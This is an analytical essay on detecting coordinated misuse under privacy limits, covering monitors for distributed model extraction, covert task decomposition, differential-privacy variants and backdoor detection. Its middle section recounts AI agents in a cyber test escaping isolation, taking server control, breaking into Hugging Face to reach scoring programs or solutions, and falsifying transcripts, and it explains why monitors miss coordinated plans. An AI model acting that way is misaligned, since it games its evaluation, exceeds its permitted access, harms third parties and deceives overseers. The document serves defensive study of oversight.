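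These results would be hard to match in practice. The twins experiment compares the same block of reviews with and without manipulation, which no real overseer can do. In later blocks that the researchers left alone, the ratings had already drifted from the reference by 0.104 more than chance would explain, and the six changed ratings added 0.076 on average. Ordinary changes in opinion, perhaps along with unlabelled real manipulation, moved the ratings further from the reference than the inserted campaign did.

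The direction of the distortion also affects the score. In a test on a narrower set of products, changing three ratings moved many blocks closer to their reference. The score then ranked the manipulating accounts below their twins, with an ROC-AUC of 0.182. Changing nine ratings produced an ROC-AUC of 0.838.

Guo and colleagues also ranked the invented accounts, with eight ratings each, among about 1.68 million real ones. To find half of the invented accounts, an investigator would have to inspect 5,144 accounts if they were ranked by histogram score, but 907 if they were ranked by activity. But among accounts with exactly eight reviews, a typical invented account had a higher histogram score than about 93 per cent of the real ones. The score is more useful for ranking accounts with similar activity than for searching all accounts.

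A separate simulation by Guo and colleagues shows that an overseer can notice a campaign without being able to identify the accounts behind it. When the campaign ran in a fifth of the periods, the score perfectly separated its accounts from equally active ordinary ones. When it ran in every period, the histograms still showed a distortion, but the score's ROC-AUC fell to 0.507 because ordinary accounts were then just as exposed to distorted periods as the campaign's own.

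Guo and colleagues' method excludes one-off attacks, accounts that are very easy to replace and accounts whose actions can't be linked to each other. The version of the plan with thirty accounts for thirty steps is excluded for all three reasons. The method would miss the ten-account version at the first stage, because that version doesn't distort any sector's figures. Guo and colleagues changed a fifth of the ratings in each block, whereas the planners make up 0.1 per cent of each sector's accounts.

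### Groups of accounts that move together

A campaign that doesn't distort any total may still leave a pattern across accounts. Donoho and Jin simulated 1,000 variables with 500 observations each, which could represent 1,000 accounts over 500 hours. In the hardest case, 135 of the variables had a correlation of only 0.05 with one another. No single pair would stand out, but higher criticism applied to all 499,500 pairs detected the group well. This kind of test needs records of each account's activity over time, not just totals, but the accounts don't have to be linked by a shared payment card or address.

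*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, preprint, October 2026) tests a similar idea on chatbot conversations. It examines distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The organisers spread their requests over many accounts to avoid attention. Khilar assumes that the provider has failed to link these accounts through network, payment or device data and has only the text of their requests.

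The requests come from WildChat, and each scrambled internet address is treated as one account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from 56 weeks in 2023 and 2024, then ran them once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks. In each test, 50 accounts belonging to an invented campaign replaced ordinary ones. The campaign's accounts sent about 1,640 requests a week in total, or about 33 each, so none stood out by volume.

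The detectors turn every request into an embedding and summarise the topics each account returns to. They compare that summary with traffic from the previous four weeks and look for a group of accounts that deviate in the same way. They score the most suspicious group and raise an alarm if its score is higher than almost all the top scores from past weeks. The threshold is meant to produce a false alarm in 1 per cent of weeks.

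The table gives the results for the 17 later weeks. The ranges cover three detectors.

| Activity | Share of tests with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 accounts send questions from one set of machine-generated maths problems | 86–100% |
| 50 accounts mix such questions with ordinary requests | 0–57% |
| 50 accounts send requests drawn at random from real users | 0% |
| Ten accounts run a standard maths test on the model, with no intention of copying it | 87–100% |

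The first row is a success for unlinked records. In the earlier development weeks, single-account tests and higher criticism based on the accounts' individual scores both caught almost none of these campaigns. In the last row, a customer who evaluates a model through several accounts triggers the detectors as often as someone who is copying it, so Khilar concludes that the detectors detect a coordinated change of topic rather than distillation.

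False alarms occurred in 1.8 to 1.9 per cent of tests, nearly twice the target. The true rate is uncertain because many tests used the same few weeks of data. One detector had no false alarms in 960 tests from 24 development weeks, but Khilar counts these as 24 independent observations and concludes only that the detector's rate is probably below about 12 per cent.

In the development weeks, nearly all the accounts that one detector flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12 to 31 per cent of its members. If a provider already knew 30 per cent of the members, searching outward from them recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the group. This result assumes that the provider knows the campaign's size, and it relies on "oracle" thresholds, which Khilar set on the test data rather than in advance.

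Campaigns designed to blend in were harder to catch, and the detectors worked much worse when a campaign had already contaminated the past weeks they used to learn what was normal. But blending in also reduced what a campaign gained. When Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign collected, the campaigns that escaped every detector gained at most 42 per cent as much as an easily detected one. That figure comes from one model and one maths test.

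### The benign-coordination barrier

Khilar's preprint attributes most of these results to a "benign-coordination barrier." Ordinary users coordinate too, often without knowing it. Hundreds of students can bring the same problems to a chatbot before a homework deadline, and a company's software can send near-identical requests from several accounts. A detector that looks for the most coordinated group will therefore find one every week. A campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive ordinary group.

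A detector's barrier is the score that the highest-scoring ordinary group exceeds in only a small share of weeks, such as 1 per cent. A provider can estimate it from its own traffic without having seen a campaign, but a good estimate requires many campaign-free weeks because such high scores are rare.

The barrier becomes absolute when some ordinary group behaves exactly like the campaign. Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate, and suppose that such a group appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks. A test can't tell the two apart, so it fires on the ordinary group as often as it would on the campaign. The false-alarm rate is then at least $\pi$ times the power, which gives

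$$\text{power}\le\frac{a}{\pi}.$$

If a group of students or employees that resembles the campaign appears in one week out of ten, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can catch the campaign at most 10 per cent of the time. If such a group appears every week, the limit is 1 per cent, which is no better than raising alarms at random. More computing power or a better model wouldn't help, because the limit applies to every test on the same data. The provider would need other information that distinguishes the campaign from the similar group, such as a shared payment card.

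Some real campaigns may reach this limit. Khilar cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described an operation that relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is about six requests per account per day, written by people with ordinary purposes. If the accounts' traffic looks the same as other users' traffic, no test on the requests alone can identify the accounts. Khilar didn't simulate such an operation and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

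When the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary groups, an overseer can accumulate evidence over time. The average number of weeks needed is about $\ln(1/a)/D$, where $a$ is the false-alarm rate and $D$ measures how much the detector's weekly scores differ with and without the campaign. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this takes about 46 weeks if $D = 0.1$ and 92 weeks if $D = 0.05$. A month-long plan would end long before then. The calculation assumes that the campaign continues, that the weeks are independent and that the provider knows the pattern of scores in both cases.

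The barrier also changes over time. Khilar measured how strongly ordinary accounts moved together by comparing real weeks with shuffled ones, where a ratio of 1 would mean no more coordination than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later weeks. A detector that works well in one period can therefore fail in another, even if the campaign stays the same.

### When the group is a small share of the accounts

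The success rate of 86 to 100 per cent depends on the 50 campaign accounts making up an unusually large share of each test, between 14 and 50 per cent of all accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05 per cent. Khilar also tested campaigns that made up 0.4 to 2.5 per cent of larger populations and found no detector that caught them reliably with few false alarms. "For deployment at realistic colluder shares, our result is negative", Khilar writes.

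The immediate cause was that the detector had stopped finding the right accounts to group together, not the barrier. In a related test with populations of different sizes, the campaign's accounts as a group still scored above the alarm level every time. A more thorough search found 93 to 100 per cent of simple campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts, but again only with oracle thresholds. With thresholds set in advance, its false-alarm rate was 5 per cent at best, five times the target. Better search methods might therefore lower the share at which detection becomes possible, though a larger population may also contain more distinctive ordinary groups.

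The planners in the example make up 0.001 per cent of accounts, a share 2,500 times smaller than the 2.5 per cent at which Khilar's detectors were already failing. They also behave differently from the people studied in both preprints, who repeat similar acts, either rating products or asking for answers on one subject. The signal comes from that repetition, as it did in Clio's abuse cases, and is missing when the planners take three different steps. Khilar's monitor covers only accounts with at least ten requests in a week, so it would exclude ten planners who each make three requests in a month.

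## What linked records add, and what they require

The planners' steps don't show up in totals, and they repeat too little for tests on unlinked records to detect them. Linked records can make such steps easier to detect, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of investigators using them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known software flaws. The test used tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another, but many of them began exchanging messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this group broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

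METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript is one agent's history, including the reasoning it wrote before it acted.

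### How each side noticed

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security data, and it detected the attack from several signals that fitted together. Its staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and had a timeline within hours. But when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had carried it out or who was running that model.

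OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym agents and saw them using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. It then replaced the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The investigation that uncovered the attack began on 19 July with an alert about unusual requests to OpenAI's systems.

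Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response, and adds that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

The server outage shows that a crude total can reveal a large, noisy group. The June alert shows that access to records isn't enough, since responders had found the message board two weeks before the attack but let the test go on.

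Neither company could see the whole attack from its own records. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server, and these matches connected the two investigations.

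### What totals would have shown

By 20 July, the part of the server that held the message board contained about 20 million entries. METR judged from a sample that less than 5 per cent of the entries outside the board came from ordinary use. The total was therefore more than twenty times what ordinary use would explain, so anyone who knew the normal level would have seen that something was wrong.

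The total would not have shown how many agents were talking. About 1.2 million entries belonged to the message board, but more than a million of them were fragments of some 5,900 files, about 180 per file. There were only about 63,000 individual messages. A few agents sharing large files could have produced the same total as a thousand agents sending short notes.

A breakdown by purpose would have been much more alarming. On the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. Neither privacy noise nor a minimum group size would have hidden that, because the group was too large. But nobody had set up such a category beforehand, and METR found most messages hard to understand without knowing what the agents were doing when they wrote or read them. METR had to go back to the transcripts to sort the messages, so the useful total depended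 on linked records and couldn't have replaced them.

### From a search term to a list of agents

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR found only three of their authors in the transcripts. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that these transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

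OpenAI then searched for transcripts that mentioned the board's location on the server and found 1,196, which fits METR's figure of roughly 1,200 agents on the board. METR repeated its test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. It found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimates that the set covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

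Selecting agents that looked suspicious missed about 70 per cent of the activity, while selecting those that shared a channel missed less than 10 per cent. The message board and the transcripts recorded the same events independently, so linking them also let METR use one to measure what was missing from the other, which isn't possible with totals alone.

To count the attackers, METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and mark agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for example by looking for exposed credentials. It marked about 700. A list of every agent on the board would therefore have wrongly accused about 500 of them. The count of 700 is uncertain because METR could check only part of the model's work and found errors in it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account of the other agents.

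### Order, cause and motive

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent learned the real time, such as by checking a clock. In tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but a few were wrong by hours. Once METR had a timeline and knew who wrote each message, it could follow a discovery from one agent to the next. It could also trace orders, and found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that led back to a single coordinating agent.

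Linked records also pointed to a cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI could publish this comparison as an aggregate because it contains no information about any single agent, but had to join the messages to the test results to calculate it.

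The agents' motives were harder to establish. METR used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the program that would score their work or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and many wanted both. METR concludes that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scoring worked, but it had no time to check the AI's classifications in detail. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two organisations disagree about the main motive even though both could read the agents' written reasoning. An AI provider investigating human planners would have less evidence of motive, because it would see only their requests.

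The planners in the example would also be harder to catch than the agents because no single record exposes them, so an overseer would need links between records even to notice their plan. The agents' steps were not ordinary, and someone could notice the attack by reading one transcript and taking it seriously. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim comes from a test on a known case, but it is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Counting the participants and tracing their work still required links between transcripts.

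### Monitors that remember an account's past

A less ambitious form of linkage joins the separate sessions of one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. In their set-up, the attacker has a weak model that will answer anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks up the task, the strong model answers the pieces, and the weak model puts the answers together. The researchers measure the benefit to the attacker as

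$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share of a set of harmful tasks $T$ that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the share that the weak model completes alone.

They tested this on 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. The weak model alone did little better than chance. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only about 1 per cent correctly, mostly because it refused. When the attacker split the questions up, about half the answers were correct. The questions were multiple-choice, so the result measures access to knowledge, not the ability to carry out a plan.

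Detectors that examined one prompt at a time were much worse at recognising the split-up questions than at recognising jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing. Brown and colleagues argue that a monitor must consider an account's earlier questions and answers together, and call their results with such monitors promising. They assume that the provider can follow each user under a stable account or other identifier, and acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts to evade monitoring.

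Such a monitor would help only a little with the plan in the example. If each planner uses one account with one provider, the monitor can check all three steps together, but a supplier enquiry, a freight booking and a payment page look like the activity of a small business. The pieces in the benchmark are different because they add up to a question that safe models refuse, which the monitor can recognise. If the planners use thirty accounts, each account contains only one step, so the monitor has no earlier steps to combine it with.

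### Keeping the records

Investigators can link only records that still exist. When OpenAI took the compromised package server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage, which is presumably how its report can date the first note on the message board to 12 May. OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning that agents had written in earlier training runs and found that the rate of improper data sharing between agents had risen sharply during one run. Nobody had been looking for this at the time, so OpenAI could discover it only because it had kept the records.

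A provider can't link the steps of a plan if it deletes the record of each step before the next one happens. If it deletes records after 30 days and the planners wait 31 days between steps, it never holds more than one step at a time. If a customer's contract prevents the provider from storing anything, the provider can screen each request as it arrives but has no earlier requests to link it to. It could keep a running score for each account instead of the records, but the score would cover only the combinations someone had already thought to track, and the provider couldn't use it to answer new questions about past requests.

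The records also have to be accurate. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

### Knowing who is who

OpenAI had designed many of its research workloads to use the same credential for the package server. In a log that identifies users by a shared credential, one busy agent looks the same as a thousand. The agents made activity even harder to attribute by creating administrator accounts, 22 of which OpenAI later removed. METR could still tell which agents had written messages because the agents gave themselves names, used them on the board and mentioned them in their transcripts. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had also published cryptographic keys that could be used to prove who had written a message.

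People who want to hide a connection won't leave such convenient evidence, so a provider has to rely on something those people can't easily replace, such as a verified identity or a payment card. Asking every user for stronger identification would burden people who have done nothing wrong, and it still wouldn't reveal that ten properly identified people were working together.

### Covering every provider

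Linking records can fail to expose a plan if one provider doesn't take part. If each of the three sectors has a different provider and all three providers share account identifiers, a joint count of the accounts that performed all three steps almost always reveals the ten planners. If sector C's provider doesn't share its identifiers, the other two can count only the accounts that performed the steps in A and B. A test on that count would detect the plan less than 2 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier.

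OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records without any such arrangement because the attack left the same credentials, account and server name in both. Hugging Face had also announced the break-in, so OpenAI knew whom to ask. If three providers each serve one ordinary step of a plan, none of them has a break-in to announce or a reason to compare records with the others.

### Ten planners among a million accounts

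Even with complete, linked records, a provider can flag far more innocent accounts than planners' accounts, because planners are rare. Suppose it has an excellent test that flags 99 per cent of planners' accounts (its sensitivity) and clears 99 per cent of innocent ones (its specificity). Applied to a million accounts, the test would flag all or nearly all of the ten planners, along with about 10,000 innocent accounts. Roughly one flagged account in 1,000 would belong to a planner.

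In general, if a share $p$ of accounts belongs to planners, and the test has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of flagged accounts that belong to planners is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}.$$

With ten planners in a million accounts, $p$ is 0.00001. False flags far outnumber true ones because almost all accounts are innocent. If staff spent half an hour on each flagged account, one round would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to planners, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 100,000. A provider would need a very large set of accounts known to be innocent to confirm that a test was that accurate.

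This is the strongest objection to searching everyone's linked records for plans, and a somewhat better model doesn't remove it. But the objection's strength depends on how often innocent accounts match the pattern. The table compares four tests on the million accounts.

| What the provider flags | Planners flagged, on average | Innocent accounts flagged | Planners' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
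| Accounts that fail one test with 99% sensitivity and specificity | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Accounts that fail two such tests, if their errors are independent | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Accounts that performed all three steps, if ordinary users combine them only by chance | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| The same, if 200 importers also combine the steps | 10 | 201 | 5% |

The third row shows that a linked search can overcome the objection when the combination is rare. But the provider must have thought of the combination in advance and know that hardly anyone has an innocent reason for it. Both are unlikely for a new kind of plan made of ordinary steps. The second row is optimistic too, because two tests often make the same mistakes. If one test wrongly flags an importer's account, the other probably will too.

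A false flag also matters more when the provider acts on it. Flagging 10,000 accounts for another automatic check does little harm if nobody sees the result, but suspending them would punish 10,000 people to stop ten.

### Starting from a lead

The test is much more useful when investigators already have a lead. Suppose a tip identifies one planner, and 200 other accounts share a delivery address with that account or have exchanged messages with it. If the other nine planners are among them, the test with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity flags about nine planners and two innocent accounts. The share of flagged accounts that belong to planners rises from 0.1 per cent to about 82 per cent, although the test is the same.

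METR's investigation began with a known attack and a known message board, and more than half of the agents in its transcripts had taken part in the attack. Among 1,300 transcripts with 700 attackers, a test of the same quality would wrongly flag about six agents. Khilar's detectors likewise recovered nearly all of a campaign when given 30 per cent of its accounts. Neither result shows that an overseer could find a plan by searching everyone's records without a starting point.

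A quiet plan may never produce a lead. Hugging Face had a break-in to investigate, but a supplier who received an enquiry from the planners, or a freight company that received a booking, would have no reason to complain. A lead helps only if the provider was already keeping records of everyone before anyone came under suspicion, and a store of linked records is itself dangerous.

Following a lead therefore reduces the number of people investigators examine, but not the number whose records the provider keeps. Even the number examined can grow quickly. If each of the 200 connected accounts has 200 further connections, the next step reaches up to 40,000 accounts. The same test would then flag about 400 innocent people to find the same nine planners.

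## Privacy definitions that protect some people and not others

When investigators search outward from a known planner, most of the people they examine are innocent. Ordinary DP protects planners and bystanders equally, so it can't give bystanders stronger protection. Several researchers have tried to get around its limits by changing who the guarantee covers.

### Protecting everyone except the targets

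*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) divides a population into targets, such as terrorists or people with a contagious disease, and protected people, who are everyone else. An agency has a network of contacts, such as phone calls, and wants to find the targets. It can't see whether someone is a target, but it can find out by investigating them, for example through surveillance or a medical test. Investigations are costly, so the agency can carry out only a limited number, ideally about as many as there are targets.

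Each person's contacts are their private data. In the usual strict form of DP for networks, two networks are neighbouring if they differ only in one person's contacts. Protected DP also requires this person to be protected and both networks to have the same targets. A result can therefore depend heavily on contacts between two targets, but only slightly on the contacts of any one protected person. The definition does not guarantee that whether someone is a target will be hidden.

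The search begins with one known target. The agency investigates that target's contacts, then the contacts of each new target it confirms, until none are left. At each step, it picks the person with the most links to confirmed targets. The search finds every target connected to the first through a chain of other targets. This stage needs no noise because a protected person's contacts can't change which targets are found. They can affect which protected people the agency investigates, but the result lists only targets.

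Some targets may lie outside the chain. To find them, the agency computes a proximity score for each person it hasn't investigated, such as the number of contacts that person shares with confirmed targets. These scores can expose protected people. Suppose two terrorist cells have no direct contact, but members of both see the same doctor. If the doctor's contacts lead the agency to the second cell, the arrests could reveal whom the doctor knows.

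The agency therefore adds Laplace noise to every score and investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a target. It then follows that target's contacts without noise. One protected person can change a count of shared contacts by at most 1, so Kearns and colleagues use noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$. If the agency finds $g$ separate groups of targets, the total privacy loss is $(g-1)\varepsilon$, however many people it investigates.

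### Tests on actors and authors

Kearns and colleagues tested the search on networks of 235,710 film actors linked by shared films and 956,043 researchers linked by joint papers. They created artificial targets by simulating an infection that spread from one person through the network. Some infected people then became immune, which split the rest into separate groups that were still close to one another. The noise had a scale of 20, so each group after the first added 0.05 to epsilon.

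The results for the actors depended on the sizes of the groups:

- When one group was much larger than the rest, the private search found almost as many targets as a search without noise for the same number of investigations.
- When there were several fairly large groups, the private search fell further behind.
- When all the groups were small, both searches spent most of their budgets on protected people and found only a few targets.

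Kearns and colleagues measured privacy as the largest factor by which one protected person's contacts could change the probability of any result. With one dominant group, this factor levelled off at about 1.17, which corresponds to about three further groups. The factor stayed below 2 in all three cases. But their full proof covers a variant that uses four times as much noise for the same epsilon. By that standard, the noise in the experiments would justify a factor of about 1.9 instead of 1.17.

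### Ten planners as targets

The search would work well if the ten planners had exchanged messages through one provider and investigators already knew one of them. All ten would form a single group, so the provider could find the other nine without adding noise. If each account has 200 contacts, the provider would check at most 2,000 accounts, because it follows only the contacts of confirmed planners. If it followed everyone's contacts for two steps, it could have to check 40,000.

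This depends on a check that reveals whether an account belongs to a planner. A medical test can show whether someone is infected, but the planners' requests look ordinary even to someone who reads them. Kearns and colleagues also assume that a person's status never changes and that the check is always accurate.

Even a small error rate could make the search keep spreading through innocent accounts. Suppose the check wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. When the search follows the 200 contacts of a wrongly flagged account, the check wrongly flags about two more, and each of those leads to about two others. To keep the mistakes from multiplying, the check would have to flag fewer than one innocent account in 200.

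The search also depends on recorded contacts. If the planners have never exchanged messages and have no contacts in common, the proximity scores are useless. A provider that knows one planner among a million accounts would then have to check about 100,000 accounts on average to find a second.

Shared contacts would help only if there were many. With noise of scale 20, an account that shares 20 contacts with a known planner is only about 2.7 times as likely to get a very high score as an account that shares none. Among a million accounts, many would get high scores by chance, and most of the high scores would belong to innocent people.

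Protected DP limits what outsiders can learn from the list of targets, but the agency still sees everyone's contacts. The definition also doesn't count an investigation as a loss of privacy. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could satisfy protected DP with $\varepsilon = 0$ by investigating the whole population, since it wouldn't need to use the contacts. They reject this approach because of its cost and because society may not accept background checks on everyone.

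### When protection depends on other people's records

Protected DP needs a fixed division between targets and everyone else. Anomalies don't fit this model, because whether a record is anomalous depends on the other records, and a list of anomalies would itself reveal something about the data. Asif and colleagues designed sensitive privacy for this situation.

A record is anomalous if at most $\beta$ records, counting itself, lie within a set distance of it, and normal otherwise. A record is sensitive if it is normal, or if adding or removing at most $m$ records, where $m$ is small, could make it normal. Equivalently, at least $\beta+1-m$ records lie within the set distance. With $\beta = 50$ and $m = 5$, a record is sensitive if at least 46 records lie within that distance.

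Sensitive privacy also changes how far apart two datasets are. Under ordinary DP, the distance is the number of records that someone must add or remove to turn one dataset into the other. Under sensitive privacy, each step must add or remove a record that is sensitive in at least one of the two datasets on either side of the step. If $d(x,y)$ is the smallest number of such steps between $x$ and $y$, then

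$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon d(x,y)}\Pr[M(y)\in E].$$

A sensitive record gets the usual protection because removing it takes one step. An isolated record isn't sensitive, so it can't be removed in one step. Removing it may require adding and removing many other records, which makes the number of steps, $d$, large and the guarantee weak. If no sequence of steps can remove it, the definition gives no guarantee.

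Asif and colleagues use this extra freedom to build a test that asks whether a given record is present and anomalous. The test gives the wrong answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon(\lambda-1)}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a lower estimate of the distance to the nearest dataset with the opposite answer. When $\lambda = 1$, this is the minimum error for a single record under ordinary DP. For an isolated record, $\lambda$ is $\beta+1-m$, so the error shrinks quickly as $\beta$ grows.

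The table adds sensitive privacy to the experiments described earlier, which used randomly drawn records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Dataset | Records | $\beta$ | Average error, ordinary DP | Average error, sensitive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 1,022 | 0.475 | practically 0 |
| Truck failures | 60,000 | 282 | 0.475 | practically 0 |
| Synthetic | 20,000 | 97 | 0.475 | 0.00003 |
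| Mammography | 11,183 | 55 | 0.475 | 0.002 |
| Thyroid disease | 3,772 | 18 | 0.475 | 0.087 |

The thyroid result follows directly from the formula. With $\beta = 18$ and $m = 1$, $\lambda$ is 18 and the error is 0.087.

These errors measure how well the private test matches the distance rule's answers, not how well the rule finds fraud or disease. The test also makes the same errors on normal records as the DP version. In the mammography data, the private test found nearly all the anomalies, but about four in five of the records it flagged were normal.

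Asif and colleagues say that anomalies usually keep some privacy and that the most unusual records keep the least. By the error formula, the test's answer for an isolated record in the thyroid data reveals as much as ordinary DP would allow with an epsilon of about 2.4. In the card-fraud data, the equivalent epsilon is about 103, which is practically no protection.

### Why ordinary-looking planners stay protected

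This freedom doesn't extend to normal records. In *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy*, Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou (2021) state that every normal record is sensitive whatever the value of $m$, and that their test is no more accurate on sensitive records than the best DP test.

In the example, each planner's freight booking resembles about 10,000 others, so it is normal, and therefore sensitive, unless $\beta$ is very large. Removing all ten planners' bookings takes ten steps, as under ordinary DP, so the limits on detection calculated earlier still apply.

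The result changes if one provider serves all three sectors and treats each account's monthly combination of steps as one record. About 11 accounts then have the three-step combination, ten belonging to planners and one that has it by chance. If the rule counts only identical combinations as similar, with $\beta = 50$ and $m = 5$, 11 is below the 46 required for a record to count as sensitive, so the planners lose their protection. The provider could then report, without adding noise, that a rare combination exists.

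Many innocent users would lose protection too. In the earlier example with 50 sectors, about 13,800 accounts use three or more sectors by chance. Nearly all of them would lose protection alongside ten planners, because few other accounts share their combination of sectors.

If 200 importers also combine the three steps, the combination is normal and the planners are protected again. Raising $\beta$ above 210 or so would make the combination anomalous, but it would also expose the importers. A rule based on rarity can also miss a plan because it is large. If the planners added 40 accounts that perform the same three steps, the combination would reach 51 accounts and count as normal.

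If the planners use a separate account for each of the thirty steps, each account has an ordinary history that includes only one step. Sensitive privacy could then help only if the provider defined an anomaly over groups of linked accounts, such as all the accounts with one delivery address. Asif and colleagues allow many kinds of anomaly rule, but to apply this one the provider would have to link the accounts first. Each account might also belong to several groups through its address, payment card and messages, so removing one account could change several records. Because the definition protects one record at a time, the guarantee for an account would be weaker than the stated epsilon.

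In both papers' experiments, each query concerns one record. Asif and colleagues describe this as a first step towards finding all the anomalies in a dataset. Privacy loss adds up across queries about similar records, but not across queries about records that are far apart. A coordinated group may consist of similar records.

### Searching a group at a time

Another approach tests people in groups instead of one by one. *Differentially Private Noisy Search with Applications to Anomaly Detection (Abstract)*, by Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, starts from group testing, which the US military used in the Second World War to screen recruits for syphilis. A laboratory could test many people together, clear them all if the result was negative, and divide them into smaller groups if it was positive. If the answers were exact and one person among a million was infected, repeated halving would find that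 person in about 20 rounds.

Bittner and colleagues define anomaly-restricted DP, which protects only people who aren't anomalous. Their search adds noise to the answer for each group, so it needs repeated queries to give a reliable result. They report that the search performs well in some cases, with the usual loss of accuracy as privacy gets stronger.

According to Asif and colleagues, this definition requires the data to contain only one outlier, so it doesn't fit a plan with ten participants. Group search also needs a question whose answer changes when a planner is in the group. A question about freight bookings wouldn't work, because the planners' bookings look like everyone else's. A question about accounts that perform all three steps could work, but someone would have to link the steps first.

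### Training a model to ignore outliers

DP can also help detection when the provider uses it to train a model of normal behaviour rather than applying it to the final answer. The model learns to predict or reconstruct ordinary records, and the provider flags records on which the model makes large errors. If the training data include unusual records, the model may memorise them and make only small errors on them, so the provider would not flag them. DP training limits how much any single example can affect the model, so errors on rare examples should stay large.

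Du, Jia and Song (2019) tested this in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* with a model that reconstructs images. They mixed pictures of letters into 60,000 training images, mostly handwritten digits, and checked whether the model's errors revealed the letters. During training, they capped each example's influence (clipping) and then added noise. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 100.

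When letters made up 10 per cent of the images, the score rose from 72 without DP to 97 with it. At 0.1 per cent, the model without DP already scored 99.9, so DP could improve it very little. Too much noise ruined the model and lowered the score at 0.1 per cent to 66. Ten planners among a million accounts are a hundred times rarer than the rarest letters in this test, so memorisation is probably not the main obstacle to finding them.

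Du and colleagues also tried the method on logs from a file system. The training data contained only normal sessions, and the test data included 16,838 abnormal ones. The best published version of the existing detector missed 619 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. With DP training, one version missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms, while another missed 123 but raised 1,040.

A third experiment comes closer to coordination because an attacker alters a group of training images for a common purpose. The attacker adds a small mark to many images and gives each a false label, so that the finished model misreads any image with the mark. The table shows how well the model's errors revealed the altered images.

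| Share of images the attacker altered | Score, ordinary training | Score, clipping without noise | Best score, clipping with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73 | 91 | 93 |
| 1% | 27 | 92 | 95 |
| 5% | 15 | 95 | 95 |

Ordinary training did worse as the group grew, because the model had more chances to learn the trick. Clipping prevented this almost entirely, and adding noise helped little more. But a differential privacy guarantee requires noise, and even the largest amount tested was far too small to give a meaningful one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for limiting each example's influence than for differential privacy itself.

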